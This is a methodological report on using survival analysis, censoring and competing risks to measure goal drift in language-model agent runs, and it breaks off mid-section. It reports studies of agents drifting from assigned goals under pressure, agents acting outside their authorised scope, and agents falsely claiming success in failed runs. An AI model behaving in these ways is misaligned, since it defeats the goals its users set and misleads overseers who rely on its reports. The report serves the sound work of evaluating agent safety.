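# Survival analysis of goal drift in language-model agent runs, with censoring and competing risks

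## Why agent runs need time-to-event analysis

Survival analysis, or time-to-event analysis, is the branch of statistics that studies how long an event takes to happen when observation of some cases ends before the event occurs. The event is traditionally a patient's death, but it can also be a machine part breaking or a customer cancelling a subscription. In this report, the event is goal drift, which occurs when an AI agent built on a language model departs from the goal its user or developer assigned, even though it could still act on that goal.

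A language-model agent works in a loop. The model produces text, the software around it turns part of that text into an action (a search, a file edit, a trade), and the environment returns a result, which goes into the model's input for the next round. Each pass through the loop is a step. A run is one execution of the agent on one task, from its first step until something ends it. In *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks for agents, an attempt at a task can end in success, failure or time-out. Time-outs are common because experimenters set a budget, the largest number of steps or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that a run may use. They set one because steps cost money and a run could in principle go on indefinitely.

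Chen and colleagues list quiet drift from the goal among the failures that single-step tests miss. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) deliberately induced such drift in *Technical Report*, an early evaluation of the problem. They had an agent manage the portfolio of an imaginary firm with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, then sent it emails from unhappy stakeholders and news of more profitable competitors. None of these messages told the agent to change its goal. Each step was one trading quarter, and an agent had drifted if it began buying high-emission stocks. All four models in the study, which are now old, drifted to some degree.

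### Twenty invented runs

Suppose that someone runs one agent 20 times on an open-ended assignment like this one, with a budget of 50 steps. Because the assignment is open-ended, no run can end by completing it. Some runs drift. In others the agent breaks down, meaning that it crashes, falls into a loop or loses its capability through its own behaviour, and from then on pursues no goal coherently. The remaining runs stop at the 50-step limit, except for two that use up their token allowance at step 30. The data are invented, and small enough to check by hand.

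| Step | Runs still under observation with no event, just before the step | Drifts | Breakdowns | Budget stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 25 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 (token cap) |
| 40 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 (step limit) |
| Total | | 8 | 7 | 5 |

A run that drifts may well carry on afterwards. Only its first drift counts, so it leaves the table at that step.

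Eight of the agent's 20 runs drifted, a rate of 40%. But this rate counts the seven runs that broke down as runs without drift. Four of those broke down before any run had drifted, and it seems odd to say that an agent kept to its goal because it crashed at step 5. Excluding the breakdowns raises the rate to 8 of 13, or 62%.

Both figures are correct as counts, but both have flaws. The 40% figure counts a crashed run as 50 steps without drift. The 62% figure excludes seven runs that stayed on their goal for five or 20 steps before crashing, and is based on 13 runs chosen by an outcome that nobody could have known at the start. Both figures count the five runs stopped by the budget as runs that do not drift, although two of them were stopped at step 30 and might have drifted later. Which figure is more accurate depends on what we want to know about the crashes and what we assume about the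 runs that the budget cut short.

### What a rate at the end of the budget leaves out

Neither percentage shows when the agent drifts. Half of the drifts in the table come at step 10. A second agent whose eight drifts all came at step 48 would have the same 40%, but that difference matters to an operator who plans to check the work every 15 steps. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) makes the same criticism of tests of chatbots under hostile questioning, arguing that an aggregate score doesn't distinguish a model that degrades at the first challenge from one that degrades only after many turns.

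Early and late failures may also differ in kind. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports on 84,540 episodes modelled on the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent either waits for a larger reward or claims a smaller one, which ends the episode. Bogdanov and colleagues sorted the reasons that agents wrote just before claiming. The share about impulse or craving fell from 42.6% in the first six steps to 16.0% in the last six, by which point cost-benefit arguments had become the largest group, at 42.4%. They treat these reasons as text and not as evidence of what caused the claim, which seems right. Still, knowing that the mix changes would be useful to someone trying to prevent the failures, and a total count of failures does not show this change.

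A score averaged over the whole run loses the timing of drift, just as a final rate does. Arike and colleagues compute their score by comparing the share of available money that went into goal-aligned stocks over the whole test phase with the same share in a run without pressure. If the budget is equal every quarter, an agent that invests correctly for 15 quarters and then wrongly for 15 gets the same final score as one that does the reverse. They also plot the score at every step, computed as if the test had ended there. This recovers some of the timing, but each point still averages over everything before it.

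The drift rate also depends on the step budget, so a rate reported without its budget is close to meaningless, and rates from different budgets are not comparable. If the 20 invented runs are stopped at step 20, 4 of them have drifted, or 20%. The rate for the same agent is 35% at step 30 and 40% at step 50. The effect can be much larger than this. An agent with a constant 2% chance of drifting at each step, and no other way for its runs to end, has drifted in 18% of runs by step 10, 64% by step 50 and 87% by step 100.

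One also cannot calculate the chance per step from a rate and its budget alone, because a run may end in another way first. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) gives an example about agents that act outside their authorised scope. In it, an agent has the same chance of completing its task as of escaping its scope at every attempt. If both chances are 1%, 9.2% of executions escape within ten attempts. If both are 10%, 44.6% do. With no limit on attempts, each agent would end up escaping in half of its executions, but the second would do so sooner.

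(Cutting the same runs off earlier, as above, assumes that the agent would have behaved no differently under a shorter budget. An agent that knows its budget might. Of the 102 agent-safety evaluations that Bouke audited, 90 did not state whether the agent knew.)

The last problem is that a single rate combines runs observed for very different lengths of time, from five to 50 steps in the example. This matters most when comparing agents. An agent that crashes often has fewer steps in which to drift, so it will tend to show a lower drift rate than an agent that crashes less but has the same tendency to drift. An agent that always crashes on its first step has a drift rate of zero. Correcting for this requires knowing how each run ended, which published evaluations often do not report. Of Bouke's 102 evaluations, 79 did not separate running out of budget from failing. That count includes evaluations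 that never mentioned the distinction, so the data may exist unpublished for some of them.

### The basic quantities

All of these difficulties call for counting, at each step, how many runs could still have drifted and how many of them did.

Count time in steps, $t = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, and let $T$ be the step at which a run has its first event of any kind, drift or breakdown. The survival function is the probability that a run gets past step $t$ with no event:

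$$S(t) = P(T > t), \qquad S(0) = 1.$$

In an agent run, the survival probability is the chance that after $t$ steps the agent is still working and still on its goal. Because the agent can either stop working or drift from its goal, "event-free survival" is a more exact name.

The hazard is the probability of an event at step $t$ for a run that has reached that step without one:

$$h(t) = P(T = t \mid T \ge t).$$

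It is the risk that an operator faces at the next step with an agent that has behaved well so far. Survival and hazard carry the same information. To get past step $t$, a run must get past step $t-1$ and then avoid an event at step $t$, so $S(t) = S(t-1)\,(1 - h(t))$. Applying this repeatedly from the first step, as Chen (2024), in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*, does, gives

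$$S(t) = (1 - h(1))(1 - h(2)) \cdots (1 - h(t)).$$

The risk set at step $t$ is the group of runs still under observation and event-free just before that step. Its size, given in the second column of the table, is the denominator of every estimated hazard. The set shrinks whenever a run drifts, breaks down or hits a limit. At step 10 it holds 16 runs, of which four drift, so the estimated hazard of drift is 4/16, or 25%. Dividing by 20 would count four runs that had already broken down and could no longer drift.

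We can check the product formula on the invented data. Up to step 25, the fractions of the risk set that remain without an event are 16/20, 12/16, 9/12 and 6/9. Their product is 6/20, or 30%, which matches a simple count because six of the 20 runs remain. At step 30, two runs leave without an event, and from then on the simple count no longer works.

Those two runs are right-censored. They were event-free up to a known step, and what would have happened afterward is unknown ("right" because the missing part lies to the right on a time axis). In agent runs, the usual cause is the budget. If $C$ is the step at which observation would stop, the data contain only the smaller of $T$ and $C$, and which one it was. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) sets up agent runs this way, with a limit on interaction steps as the censoring time. Li and colleagues censor conversations that are still correct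 after eight turns. The standard methods require censoring to be unrelated to when the event would have occurred. This assumption is easy to defend for a step limit that the experimenter fixes in advance, but harder for the token cap, because a run that uses many tokens may be going badly.

A competing event is an ending after which the event of interest can no longer happen in that run. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a breast cancer patient who dies of an unrelated cause. For an agent, the equivalent is a breakdown. Breakdowns differ from budget stops, even though the experimenter sees no drift in either case. A run that the budget stops at step 50 might have drifted at the next step if it had continued, but a run that has crashed can't continue.

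To keep the kinds of event apart, split the hazard. The cause-specific hazard of drift, $h_{\text{drift}}(t)$, is the probability that a run drifts at step $t$, given that it has reached that step with no event of either kind. Breakdown has its own, $h_{\text{break}}(t)$. If a step can hold at most one first event, the two add up to the whole:

$$h(t) = h_{\text{drift}}(t) + h_{\text{break}}(t).$$

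Breakdowns end some runs that might otherwise have drifted later. The cumulative incidence of drift, which is the probability that a run has drifted by step $t$ when breakdowns can end it first, therefore depends on the hazards of both drift and breakdown.

### Where the methods come from

Chen traces survival analysis back to the life tables of the seventeenth century. John Graunt already faced missing times in his 1662 table. The London records gave causes of death but not ages, so he largely guessed the ages from the causes. Edmond Halley used a better table in 1693 to price annuities. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published their study of what is now the standard estimator of survival from censored data in 1958, and by the 1970s and 1980s there were textbooks, mostly from statistics, medicine and reliability engineering. According to *Understanding competing risks*, survival methods went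 from occasional use in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in the late 1970s to being the journal's leading statistical procedure by 2005.

Researchers have applied survival analysis to language models, and to agents in particular, mainly since 2025, although a few had used it earlier to predict when a conversation would end. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, from May 2025, Ord (2025) treated published success rates on tasks of different lengths as a survival curve. A constant chance of failure per minute fitted the data roughly as well as the original curve, and would give each agent a half-life. These minutes measure how long a human would need for the task, not how many steps the agent has taken. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that later analyses, one of them by Ord, found a falling hazard instead, and disputes that such data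 can show whether the hazard is constant or falling. In June 2025, *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) measured time as the number of repeated outputs from a model, with an unsafe output as the event. In October, Li and colleagues measured it in turns of conversation, with the first wrong answer as the event.

Competing events came later still. Bouke points out that the studies that had fitted survival curves to large sets of agent runs modelled only one kind of event. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) models two, correct and incorrect answers, and treats responses still unfinished at the token limit as censored, but it studies a model reasoning towards an answer rather than an agent acting in an environment. The events in this literature are mostly related to goal drift rather than instances of it. The closest are perhaps the premature claims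 that Bogdanov and colleagues count. In their design, a claim ends the episode at once, so nobody has to judge from the agent's conduct when the departure began.

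## Choosing the clock and defining the drift event

Few tasks include an act as clear-cut as a claim that ends the episode. To fill in a table like the one for the 20 invented runs, researchers must first decide where step 1 falls, what a step contains and what an agent must do to have drifted. These decisions can change an estimated hazard substantially, and they differ considerably across published studies of goal drift.

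### When the clock starts

In a simple run, time zero is when the agent receives its goal, and its first action is step 1. Bogdanov and colleagues instead number their steps from 0 to 19, and they report an initial claim rate of 6.2%, rising to 17.6% by the end. If "initial" means the first decision, about a third of all claims fall at time 0, where the survival function should equal 1. Renumbering from 1 fixes the formula, but it doesn't settle whether an agent that takes the small reward at its first opportunity has drifted from the goal or never adopted it. Reporting such runs separately seems cleaner, since the remedy for a goal that was never adopted is probably a better prompt, not closer monitoring at step 15.

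Choosing the clock is harder when an experiment has several phases. In one of their settings, Arike and colleagues told the agent to maximise profits until the fund reached $5 billion, and only then to minimise emissions. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, and they did not score it. If the clock starts at the first quarter, the data include up to 64 quarters in which the design rules out drift, so the estimated hazard there is zero. The clock should instead start at the switch to minimising emissions, with the length of the profit phase treated as a property of the run, like the choice of model.

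The 20 runs of each model in this setting also continue from a single recorded profit phase, so they show only how much behaviour varies after that one history. They carry less information than 20 separate starts would, because the variation between histories is unknown.

When a model takes over a run that has already drifted, we can't time its first departure from the goal, but we can time its return. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 quarters in the same trading simulation and then had another model continue the run for ten more. Time zero for the second model is quarter 31, but the behaviour it inherits is already off the goal, so the first departure has already happened. A return to the goal is a different event with its own hazard.

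### Steps, turns, tokens and hours

Measuring time in steps suits most questions about agents, because at each step the agent makes a choice that could be a departure from the goal. Studies define a step differently. Some work counts a trading quarter with several tool calls as one step, while other work counts each call as a step.

Turns, or user messages, suit conversations where the pressure to drift comes with each message. They fit autonomous work badly, because an agent can take many steps within one turn. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies persona drift, a change in a coding assistant's manner of answering, which is related to goal drift but distinct from it. One of its sessions has 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps, or nearly eight steps per turn.

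Tokens are a natural clock if the length of the context itself is suspected of causing drift. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Drift scores were mostly much lower than after a real profit phase of the same length. They then filled the agent's side of the history with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these examples, which they took as a sign that agents imitate patterns in their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The repeated-token result is still a reason to doubt that a token clock is right for this kind of drift.

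Wall-clock time suits an operator who checks the work every hour, or an environment that changes while the agent is thinking, but a slow server lengthens it without giving the agent more chances to drift. Human task time, the clock in Ord's half-life analysis, measures the size of a task before the run begins. It suits comparisons between tasks but does not mark position within a run, so "the hazard at minute 40" has no direct meaning for an agent halfway through its work. Some time units only label the steps of a simulation. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) counts in simulated minutes, and at each one the agent decides whether to keep waiting.

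Hazards in different units are not comparable, because the exchange rate between the units differs from one agent to another. Suppose that a step uses $k$ tokens and that the hazard per step is a constant $h$. The hazard per 1,000 tokens is then

$$1 - (1 - h)^{1000/k}.$$

Changing the clock from quarters to tokens can reverse the ranking of two models without any change in their behavior. In the 64-quarter profit phases that Arike and colleagues recorded, GPT-4o mini used 69,583 tokens and Claude 3.5 Haiku used 115,340, or about 1,090 and 1,800 per quarter. If their hazards were 2% and 2.5% per quarter (invented figures), Haiku would have the higher hazard per quarter but the lower hazard per 1,000 tokens, at 1.4% against 1.8% for GPT-4o mini.

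The choice of clock can also change the shape of the hazard. GPT-4o averaged about 1,120 tokens per quarter in a 16-quarter phase and 1,440 in a 64-quarter one. If an agent's steps get longer during a run, a hazard that is constant per step falls per token. A claim that drift becomes less likely over time is therefore incomplete without a stated clock. Readers can convert between steps and tokens if a paper reports the token count for each step alongside the event times.

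### What counts as a departure

The simplest drift event is a single forbidden act, such as claiming the reward, sending a payment or editing a file outside the permitted folder. Software can detect the act in the log and identify the exact step at which it occurred. This definition works when one act is enough to matter. Much goal drift doesn't fit it because, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains, drift builds up gradually from actions that each look plausible in their immediate context.

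Even where software can count violations, the violation rate at each step differs from the hazard of a first violation, which covers only runs that have not yet broken the constraint. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) plots the mean violation score at each time step across ten runs and finds that violations tend to become more frequent. That average includes runs that have already broken the constraint. If three of the ten runs violate it at step 5 and keep doing so, the average stays at 30% or more from then on, even though the hazard of a first violation may be zero.

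A second approach compares each step with a plan. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, labels a step as aligned, as an abandonment of the plan, or as the right action on the wrong object. When he switched off the code that stored the agent's plan, abandonment rose from none of the scored steps to essentially all of them. That holds for two of the three runs. The third never produced enough material for a reference plan, and Arjmandi reports its drift as undefined and not as zero, which is the right treatment, since entering a zero would have added a faithful run to the data. (The agents completed no level of any game in 52 runs, so the result concerns how to measure drift and says nothing about doing the task well.)

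The trading studies use a third approach, a continuous score, which someone must then convert into an event.

### Two trading studies and their scores

Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with 20 random seeds in each condition. They gave each model a cumulative score for its shortfall in goal-aligned investment compared with a run without pressure. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores after 30 quarters of pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. A more emphatic prompt, with the words "your one and only goal", nearly eliminated this drift.

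The agents had a harder time changing goals after a profit phase, even with the insistent prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted from the goal through its purchases in 240 runs, although it sometimes kept a little stock that it should have sold. A separate score measures such inaction by comparing final holdings with those in a baseline run, and it was consistently higher than the score for purchases.

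Menon and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models, among them GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, usually with ten seeds. They replaced the cumulative score with one that describes only the current quarter:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{A_t - M_t}{B_t},$$

where $A_t$ is the amount in goal-aligned stocks, $M_t$ the amount in misaligned ones and $B_t$ the total budget. It runs from 0 for full adherence to 1 for complete drift, and it can return to zero. Every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at zero for 30 quarters under pressure, apart from small fluctuations. After a takeover from a drifting GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash took on its drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini held to the assigned goal consistently. In a hospital version, where the agent orders a queue of emergency patients, most models recovered much better.

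Neither study reports event times, and they can't be recovered from the published curves, which are averages over seeds. An average of 0.3 could mean that three runs in ten have drifted completely or that all ten have drifted slightly. With a threshold of 0.5, there are three events in the first case and none in the second. So the analysis first requires the score of every run at every quarter.

The next step is to choose a threshold, which depends partly on how the score is constructed. Suppose that an agent stops investing and leaves its money idle. Arike and colleagues count idle money as drift because the prompts keep reminding the agent to invest, so their score for this agent would approach the maximum. Under the formula that Menon and colleagues print, the same agent scores 0.5, as does an agent that splits its money evenly between the two goals. An analyst can't tell from the score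 alone whether the idle agent has drifted or broken down, and needs to check the record of how the run ended.

Menon and colleagues use cut-offs in two side experiments. In one, a run counts as following the original goal if its score averages below 0.2 over ten quarters, and in the other, a run counts as having switched goals if its average is above 0.8. These cut-offs classify whole runs but don't identify when drift occurred. A run with nine perfect quarters and one complete departure averages 0.1, so it would count as following the original goal.

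A cumulative score also detects late departures with a longer delay than early ones. Suppose an agent with an equal budget each quarter invests perfectly for $k$ quarters and then puts everything into the wrong stocks. Measured against a baseline of perfect adherence, its cumulative score at quarter $n$ is $(n-k)/n$, which reaches the 0.2 threshold when $n = 1.25k$. After four good quarters, the score crosses the threshold in quarter 5, as soon as the departure begins. After 20 good quarters, it crosses in quarter 25, four quarters after the departure began. After 25, it would cross in quarter 32, but the run stops at 30, so the run is recorded as censored with no drift. An analyst using this score would therefore find few late departures regardless of what the agent did. Recovering the quarterly investments and scoring those instead fixes the problem.

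Two smaller problems remain in dating drift. The first is that the simulation offers no investments in about one quarter in five, and Menon and colleagues carry the last score forward through those quarters. This is sensible for drawing a curve, but for event times it would be better to mark those quarters as unmeasured, because a carried-forward score cannot show a departure starting or ending. The second is that a failure to sell doesn't happen at a particular moment. Dating it requires a deadline fixed in advance, such as "has not sold half of the high-emission stock by the third quarter after the switch", and holdings for every quarter, not only the last.

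### How the threshold and the run length interact

*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) simulates drift in a simple agent that contains no language model. A program draws tool calls at random, and from step 50 it gradually changes the mix of tools, the depth to which the agent delegates work to other agents, or the broader context of the task, which also shows up as a change in the tools. A deviation score combines the difference between current and initial tool use, the average riskiness of the tools, and the change in delegation depth. Fernandez ran each kind of drift once for 300 steps and once for 1,000, and recorded when the score first reached 0.20.

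| Kind of drift | Step of crossing in the 300-step run | Step of crossing in the 1,000-step run |
|---|---|---|
| Tool choice | 256 | 794 |
| Delegation depth | 130 | 336 |
| Context | 258 | 802 |

If Fernandez had stopped the 1,000-step runs at step 300, all three would have been censored, and the agent would have appeared free of drift. Yet the runs he planned to last 300 steps all crossed the threshold. He describes the settings as identical, but the crossings fall at nearly the same fraction of the way through the drift in both versions: 82% and 78% for tool choice, 32% and 30% for delegation, and 83% and 79% for context. Apparently the program spreads the same total change over the length of the run. The step budget therefore set the speed of the drift as well as the end of observation, so a short run doesn't show what happens in the first part of a long one. The same applies to any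 experiment whose pressure follows a schedule tied to the planned run length, so its event times reflect the schedule at least as much as the agent.

The threshold matters just as much. At the end of the 300-step runs, the scores for tool choice and context were 0.217 and 0.213. If the scores only ever rose, as Fernandez says they did, raising the threshold by 0.02, to 0.22, would have changed two of the three runs from events to censored runs. The 1,000-step versions of those two runs ended at 0.229 and 0.227, so they would still have crossed it. Nobody can derive the right threshold from first principles, so a study of real agents should plot the time to detection against the threshold, as Fernandez does.

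All six runs used the same random seed, so we can't tell from them how much the crossing times vary. A separate test with a scripted stand-in for a language model used six seeds, and the score crossed 0.20 between steps 168 and 190.

The simulation also separates the onset of drift from its detection, which real data tend to merge. Drift began at step 50 by construction, and the score crossed the detection threshold 80 to 208 steps later in the 300-step runs. The paper's summary mixes the two when it describes detection within 9 to 258 steps of drift onset. The 9 is measured from onset (in another test, with a threshold of 0.30), but the 258 is measured from the start of the run.

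### When the grader makes mistakes

Where no formula can score adherence, a person or, more often, another language model reads each step and judges whether the agent is still on its goal. Such a grader makes many judgements per run, and small error rates add up. If it wrongly flags 1% of faithful steps, and its errors are independent, the chance that a perfectly faithful run of 50 steps receives at least one flag is

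$$1 - 0.99^{50} = 39.5\%.$$

With a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, an agent that never drifts would appear to have drifted in about two out of five 50-step runs. The false alarms would also produce a survival curve with a constant hazard of 1% per step, which someone might well mistake for a finding about the agent. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% per step lowers the share of runs that appear to drift to 4.9%.

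An easier remedy is to count a drift event only when the grader flags two steps in a row. If errors are independent, the chance of two consecutive false flags somewhere in 50 steps is about 0.5%. Over 1,000 steps it rises to 9%, so longer runs need a stricter rule.

Requiring two consecutive flags delays detection. If the grader catches 90% of the steps on which the agent is off its goal, the first flag comes after 1.1 such steps on average and the second of two consecutive flags after 2.3. At 60%, these become 1.7 and 4.4 steps. Backdating the event to the first flag of the pair would mean that a departure on the last step of a budget can never count, because no step remains to confirm it. Dating events at the confirming step avoids this, as long as readers know about the delay. The rule also misses departures that last a single step. This is desirable when an agent spends one step wording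 a report badly, but irreversible acts, such as an unauthorised bank transfer, should count at the first flag.

The 0.5% figure holds only if the grader's errors are independent, which is doubtful because the same grader applies the same interpretation of the goal at every step. If it misreads the goal, or mistakes an unusual but legitimate plan for a departure from it, it will probably make the same mistake at the next step. Suppose that after one false flag the chance of another at the next step is 30%, while the overall rate stays at 1%. Two in a row then occur in about 10% of faithful 50-step runs, 20 times the figure for independent errors. In the extreme case, the grader misreads one task in 100, flags every step of it and makes no other mistakes. Its error rate is still 1% per step, but requiring a second flag removes no false alarms.

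Errors in scoring software can be just as persistent. An early bug in Arjmandi's system assigned clicks to the wrong object 96 times in a single run and produced drift scores when no drift had happened. When scores are carried forward, as in the trading simulation, the second flag may be a copy of the first.

An evaluator should therefore measure the false-positive rate per run. To do this, the evaluator can apply the complete rule, including any confirmation step, to runs known to be faithful and count how many it flags. Runs without pressure are an obvious source, although a grader may make more errors on the tense, ambiguous text that pressure produces.

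A grader can also put a real departure at the wrong step. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) defines the onset as the first step that itself adopts an unauthorised role or objective, or that relies on unsupported evidence. Merely preparatory steps don't count. A second annotator, the model GPT-5.4-thinking, chose exactly the same step in 63.2% of cases and came within one step in 84.2%. The paper gives the sample as 21 runs, but the percentages fit 12 and 16 out of 19, so two runs probably dropped out. These departures also began abruptly, because each run received an instruction to drift at a chosen step. Agreement on gradual drift is likely to be worse. An error of one step has little effect on a survival curve over 50 steps, but it matters a good deal for identifying which message triggered the drift.

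### Scoring every tenth step

Graders cost money, so an evaluator may score only steps 10, 20, 30 and so on. If a run is on its goal at step 10 and off it at step 20, the departure happened somewhere from step 11 to step 20. Statisticians call such an event time interval-censored. Its contribution to the likelihood, the probability of the data under a given survival curve, is the chance of an event in that interval:

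$$P(10 < T \le 20) = S(10) - S(20).$$

A common shortcut is to date the event at the step where the grader found it. If the grader scores every ten steps and drift is equally likely at each step, this date is 4.5 steps late on average. The delay does little harm when every run has the same scoring schedule, and one can treat each block of ten steps as the unit of time and estimate a hazard per block. But it biases comparisons between runs with different schedules. An agent scored every 20 steps would appear to drift about 7.5 steps later than an identical agent scored every five. These comparisons need an estimator for interval-censored data.

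In the invented data, the three drifts at step 25 would be detected at step 30. No other events occur between those steps, so the estimated hazard stays at 3/9 but appears five steps later. A run that drifted at step 12 and crashed at step 17 would be worse, because the record would show only the crash. Scoring the last step before a run ends for any reason, regardless of the schedule, prevents most of these missed drifts.

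Sparse scoring is sometimes unavoidable. To test for persona drift without disturbing the session, Ding and colleagues copy the conversation, ask the model a question in the copy, and then discard the copy. They did this at 12 positions in the 9,643-step session, roughly one every 800 steps. In many models the change was already present at the earliest position. For those models, that position is only an upper limit on the time of onset, and no statistical method can recover what happened before it.

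### Drift that reverses

So far we have treated a run as either drifted or not, but real agents sometimes return to the task. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) defines the onset of drift by comparing a run with all the correct ways of doing the task. Before the onset, the run matches at least one of them, and from then on it can keep to none. (As written, any step before the first mismatch also satisfies the definition, so one has to take the latest step that does.) The paper notes that a run may look aligned again after the onset, for instance when an agent pursuing an attacker's aim happens to make a call that the original task also required. Its method assumes that every step after the onset is off the task, which keeps the problem manageable but rules out such cases.

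One way to handle reversals is to count the first departure and ignore what follows, as in the table of 20 runs. This suits cases where any departure does damage or where a monitor would stop the run at once. It needs no judgement about recovery, but it treats an agent that departs once briefly the same as one that never returns. Scores fluctuated more in Menon and colleagues' hospital simulation than in the trading one, so a low threshold there would mostly record brief departures.

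Counting only sustained departures, say five consecutive steps off the goal, excludes brief ones. The required length is arbitrary and has to be set in advance. A departure that begins at step 48 of a 50-step run can't qualify, however serious it is, because it can last at most three steps.

A multi-state model uses the whole history of a run, including what happens after the first departure. It treats "on the goal" and "off the goal" as states and estimates a probability for each move between them, with breakdown as a further state that a run cannot leave. Its results can give a very different picture from the time to first departure. For example, if an agent has a 2% chance per step of leaving its goal and a 20% chance per step of returning, and breakdowns are ignored, 64% of its runs will have departed at least once by step 50. After the early steps, however, only about 9% of runs are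 off the goal at any given moment, and only 41% of departures last five steps or more. The 64% figure is the relevant one for an operator worried about a single leaked password. An operator paying for useful hours of work needs the 9% figure, which shows how much of that time is lost.

The model has stricter data requirements. It needs a score at every step that can fall as well as rise, and enough returns to estimate their probability. The cumulative trading score falls only slowly. The simplest version also assumes that an agent 20 steps into a departure is as likely to return as one that left a step ago. That assumption is probably false if agents imitate their own recent behaviour, as Arike and colleagues suspect, because the chance of return would then depend on how long the departure has lasted.

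## Recording how each run ended

Many runs end without meeting the drift criterion, and how the analysis should treat them depends on what ended them. Each run should get one code, for whichever ending came first. Most lists of agent failures do not work this way. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model label 95 failed runs using an existing taxonomy of failure modes, and it assigned an average of 2.9 modes per run. Overlapping labels help describe a failure, but they don't show which event came first or when it happened.

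| Ending | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Event | The run meets the written criterion, whether or not it carries on afterwards |
| Task completed | Competing event | No goal remains to depart from |
| Agent's own safe stop | Competing event | The agent declares the task infeasible or hands it to a person, and takes no further action |
| Stop by a monitor | Drift, if the conduct that triggered it meets the criterion; otherwise a competing event | The monitor reacts to what the run is doing |
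| Crash caused by the agent | Competing event | The agent's own action leaves it unable to continue |
| Loop | Competing event, once it meets a written rule | The agent repeats itself and pursues no goal |
| Incoherence | Competing event | The agent's actions no longer fit any goal |
| Outside infrastructure failure | Censoring, if it strikes all kinds of run equally | A server outage has nothing to do with the agent's conduct |
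| Step cap | Censoring | The experimenter fixed the step in advance |
| Token cap | Censoring, with a flag | The experimenter fixed the limit, but the agent's use of tokens decides when the run reaches it |

### Endings from outside and endings from the run

Most of these codes depend on whether something outside the run fixed its ending or the run itself brought it about. A limit set in advance stops runs regardless of how well they are going, so the runs that continue can represent the ones it stopped. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* ensures this by having the experimenters' program draw each cut-off from a known distribution. But if an agent deletes the files it needs to operate, it has no later behaviour for other runs to represent.

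An outside cause doesn't justify treating a run as censored if that cause affects some kinds of run more than others. In a trial for *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran three models on free accounts with a daily quota. The quota ran out after the short tasks and before the long ones, so the long tasks were missing from the results and the apparent success rate was inflated by up to 15%. Before treating outages as censoring, an evaluator should check whether they are more common on some tasks, or late in a run.

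Monitors act from outside the run, but they stop the runs that look suspicious. Censoring those runs would assume that they were no more likely to drift than the rest, which is probably false if the monitor detects drift well. Bouke treats monitor stops as a separate competing risk. A monitor that only watches doesn't end runs, so it needs no ending code.

Coding a crash as censoring or as a competing event makes no difference to the estimated hazard of drift at each step, because either code removes the run from the risk set at the same point. The choice matters when the hazards are combined into a probability of having drifted by a given step. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (2018) defines censoring relative to the quantity an analyst wants to estimate. A crash is a competing event if we ask how many runs will drift in practice, but it is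 censoring if we ask how many would drift in a world without crashes. The log should therefore record what happened ("crashed at step 20 after deleting its own configuration file"), and the analyst should choose the code later.

Under that definition, if the analysis covers only the first 50 steps, the two invented runs that hit the token cap at step 30 are censored, but the three that reached step 50 without an event are not, because no data up to that step is missing.

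### Attempts to stop, and claims to have finished

A safe stop counts as an ending only if the agent actually stops. Bouke reviewed 22 incidents of agents exceeding their authorised scope. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task with a command, but a misconfiguration prevented this, and the agent tried to give up seven more times. Because the run continued, the agent could still have departed from its goal later, so the run belongs in the risk set until it actually ends. The failed attempts should be recorded in a separate field, because otherwise the agent would appear never to have tried to stop.

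A loop can also hide the fact that an agent gave up. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an agent that announced it was giving up, failed to end the run, and then announced it again. A loop detector would correctly classify this run as a loop but would not record that the agent had given up.

An agent's claim that it completed a task needs to be checked against the environment. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, found that agents fabricated success in 26% of 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks. A researcher who coded endings from the agents' final messages would record those runs as completed.

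### Telling breakdown from drift

Three checks help to separate an agent that has broken down from one that has drifted.

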